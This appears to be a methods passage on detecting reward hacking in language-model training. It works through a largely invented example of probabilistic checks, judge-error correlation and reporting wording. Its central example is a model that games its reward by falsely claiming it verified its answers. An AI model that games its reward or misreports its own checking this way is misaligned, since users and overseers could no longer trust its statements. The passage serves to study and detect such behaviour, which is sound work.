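The team scores five checkpoints instead of two because a model can improve before it starts reward hacking. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token. If the training judge in the invented run graded 16 responses to each of 64 prompts at every step, it graded 614,400 responses in all. Having a stronger judge grade another 2,500 at 20 times the price adds about 8% to the cost of judging.

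The held-out score rises at every checkpoint, so the model passes this check. Passing lowers the chance of reward hacking to 6% if the two checks make independent errors, or to 9% if their errors overlap to a plausible degree. The team uses 9%. A decline in the score after step 300 would have raised the chance to 67%.

For the third check, a program counts 20 features, such as headings, apologies and citations, in 500 responses from the starting model and 500 from the final one. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of the 20 would stand out by chance, so the team uses a level of 0.25%. The share of responses that end with a claim to have verified every point has risen from 2% to 31%, which is easily significant at this level.

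Distinct-2 could not have revealed this, because such a short sentence lowers it by only about 1%.

The team then counts the sentence at the saved checkpoints and finds it in 2% of responses at step 200, 12% at step 300 and 27% at step 400. Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of history, with a period when the exploit was rare, a sharp rise, and evidence that it kept earning reward. Suppose that, among models that passed the first two checks, 60% of hacked ones and 20% of sound ones show a suspicious rise in some feature. Finding such a rise brings the chance of a hack back up to 22%, whereas finding none would have lowered it to about 5%.

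The fourth check is a targeted search. The team deletes the sentence from the 155 final responses that contain it and has the training judge score them again, and the average reward falls by 0.20. The share of responses containing the sentence has risen by 29 percentage points, so it accounts for about 0.29 × 0.20, or 0.058, of the 0.25-point gain. The team also tests for flattery, padding and invented citations, using 300 prompts for each, and finds no increase over the starting model.

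Suppose that such a search finds a large enough effect in 63% of hacked models and in 5% of sound ones, because the feature is sometimes useful in a sound model. Finding the effect here raises the chance of a hack to 78%, whereas not finding it would have lowered the chance to 10%.

A language model can do some of this work. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late checkpoints, and it detected all six hacks in their test at a cost of about 5 cents per run. A simpler monitor that judged each checkpoint separately cost about 0.3 cents but missed three of the six. Every run in the test contained a hack, so the test did not measure either method's false-alarm rate.

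To settle the remaining doubts, reviewers read 100 responses that contain the sentence and find no sign of checking in 94 of them. Counting only that share, the worthless sentence accounts for about 0.055 points of reward, which meets the team's rule. But the margin is small. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval runs from 0.048 to 0.061, so the team should publish the estimate as well as the verdict.

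Such judgments can be quite consistent when reviewers know what to look for. In a blind test by Wang, Hao and colleagues, five of the researchers used a three-level scale to rate how visible a known exploit was in 120 responses. All five agreed on 85 responses, and at least four agreed on 101.

The reviewers also compare the final and starting models on 263 prompts, with the sentence removed from every response. The prompts must be random because responses chosen for being suspicious don't represent the model's overall quality. The reviewers prefer the final model 158 times, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 66%, so the assistant has improved even though it has also hacked its reward.

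### Why multiplying the evidence overstates it

The likelihood ratio of a result is the share of hacked models that produce it divided by the share of sound models that do. The ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, for passing the surface metrics. Suppose it is 20/90, or 0.22, for passing the held-out judge.

If the checks are independent, these ratios can be multiplied. A 30% chance is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.67 and 0.22 gives odds of 0.063, or a chance of 6%. Out of 1,000 models, 36 of the 300 hacked ones and 567 of the 700 sound ones pass both checks.

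Independence here means that passing one check doesn't change a model's chance of passing the other, among hacked models and, separately, among sound ones. This is unlikely to hold among hacked models. A model that hacks its reward with gibberish will probably fail both checks, while one that writes fluent falsehoods will pass the surface metrics and is more likely to fool the judge.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for how often two checks both miss. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

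p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The miss rates here are 0.6 and 0.2. If the checks were independent, both would miss 12% of hacked models, or 36 models. A correlation of 0.31 adds about 6 percentage points, so both miss 18%, or 54 models. If the checks are still independent among sound models, a model that passes both has a 54/(54 + 567), or 8.7%, chance of being hacked.

Using the held-out judge alone gives the same result. It passes 60 hacked models and 630 sound ones, so 60/690, or 8.7%, of the models it passes are also hacked. Of those 60 hacked models, 54 (90%) pass the surface metrics. Sound models pass them at the same rate, so in this example steady perplexity and distinct-2 add no evidence once the judge's result is known.

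*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how this kind of dependence makes the second test less sensitive among cases that the first test missed. In the example, the held-out judge flags 80% of all hacked models but only 70% of those that passed the surface metrics.

Medical data show how large the error can be. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter, covers two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in a sample of 5,556 fetuses. When both signs are present, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 194, but the true figure was 68.8. With a prior chance of 6%, the product puts the chance of Down syndrome at 92.5%, while the true figure puts it at 81%. Reassuring results overlap too, so when both signs are absent, the product is about 0.13, but the published counts give 0.17.

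Two language-model judges may overlap even more than a judge and a word count. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that grades responses without writing text. Language-model judges repeated 96.0% of those errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

As with ensembles of reward models, adding judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. However, the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sometimes ambiguous questions, so some of the shared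 errors may be reasonable readings.

Choosing a judge from a different model family may not help much either. In one set-up in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, this lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set-up, that share rose slightly.

Changing the question put to the judges may help more. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the flawed rubric only when the panel judged without it. With a rubric, the panel's members agreed with medical experts about as well as the better training judge did (79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, compared with 80.2).

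When nobody knows how much two checks overlap, a cautious option is to count only one of them. *Honey authenticity*, which discusses forensic reports about food, suggests this for strongly correlated findings. Here, counting only the held-out judge gives the right answer. It is better to measure the overlap by running every check on models known to be hacked or sound. Running later checks only on models that earlier ones flagged would generally bias the estimated error rates, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains.

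### Comparing the four kinds of check

Adversarial inspection in this table includes both the feature comparison and the targeted search.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface metrics | Gibberish, loops, heavy use of stock phrases | Fluent errors, omissions, short or rare exploits | Very low for distinct-n, low for perplexity | Longer answers, better but more uniform answers, changed sampling settings |
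| Held-out evaluator | Reward gains that a different judge does not confirm | Errors it shares with the training judge, exploits its prompts do not trigger | Moderate, depending on the judge and number of checkpoints | A judge's dislike of a harmless change in length or style |
| Human comparison | Errors and unhelpful answers that no rubric mentions | Persuasive errors, flattery, rare exploits | High, often hundreds of judgments | Chance results in small samples, dislike of an unfamiliar style |
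| Adversarial inspection | Specific exploits, including rare ones | Exploits that nobody thought to look for | Low for counts and edits, high for new prompts and expert review | Useful features that became more common, normal behavior that looks suspicious |

### When checks disagree

Suppose distinct-2 had fallen enough to raise an alarm, but reviewers clearly preferred the trained model. The alarm alone raises the chance of a hack from 30% to 63%. If 30% of hacked models and 80% of sound ones win such a comparison, and the checks are independent, the win lowers that chance to 39%. Preference training often makes good answers more alike, so the team should delete the repeated wording and rescore the responses before calling the repetition an exploit. If the reward does not change, the team can fairly conclude that the model is better but less varied.

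If the held-out score falls while surface metrics stay flat, the drop matters more than the flat metrics. The team should read the responses on which the two judges differ most, and compare responses of similar length in case the held-out judge gives long responses lower scores just for their length.

If the same judges prefer the trained model when they use the rubric but the starting model when they don't, as in the medical rubric experiment, the rubric is probably flawed, and training with a more accurate judge would not fix it.

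If reviewers prefer the new answers but find them less accurate, the team should not report the preference as an improvement in quality. If every average score rises but a search finds an exploit, as in the worked example, the finding is still valid, because the search shows where part of the reward came from and the averages measure only overall performance.

### What to write and what to disclose

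The wording should depend on which checks the team ran.

| Results | Wording they justify |
|---|---|
| Steady surface metrics and no other check | "Perplexity and distinct-2 changed little." This says nothing about whether the gains are real. |
| Steady surface metrics and a rising held-out score | "A separate judge also scored the model higher. We did not search for exploits." |
| The same, plus a human preference and a search that finds nothing | "Reviewers preferred the model, and we found none of the exploits listed here." |
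| An exploit, but a better model overall | "The model improved, but part of its reward came from an exploit." |
| Rising reward, but lower quality according to reviewers who checked the content | "Training overoptimized the reward and made the model worse." |

None of these patterns justifies "no reward hacking occurred".

Readers also need enough detail to judge the checks themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A paper that makes a claim about reward hacking should disclose:

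- The rule for deciding that something is a hack, and whether the team set it before seeing the results.
- The number of prompts, responses, checkpoints and training runs, with confidence intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, because they could not afford to repeat the runs.
- The name and version of the model that computed perplexity, of the training judge and of the held-out judge, along with any data or instructions the judges share.
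- The sampling settings and average response length for the starting and final models.
- Every exploit the team searched for, including those it did not find, with the number of prompts for each and the starting model's results.
- The reviewers' expertise, the time they had, what they could check, and whether they saw random or selected responses.

The team in the example could write: "Reviewers preferred the trained model on 60% of 263 random prompts. But the model learned to claim that it had verified its answers, and these claims account for about 0.055 of the 0.25-point rise in reward (95% interval 0.048 to 0.061). We found no increase in flattery, padding or invented citations in tests with 300 prompts each."
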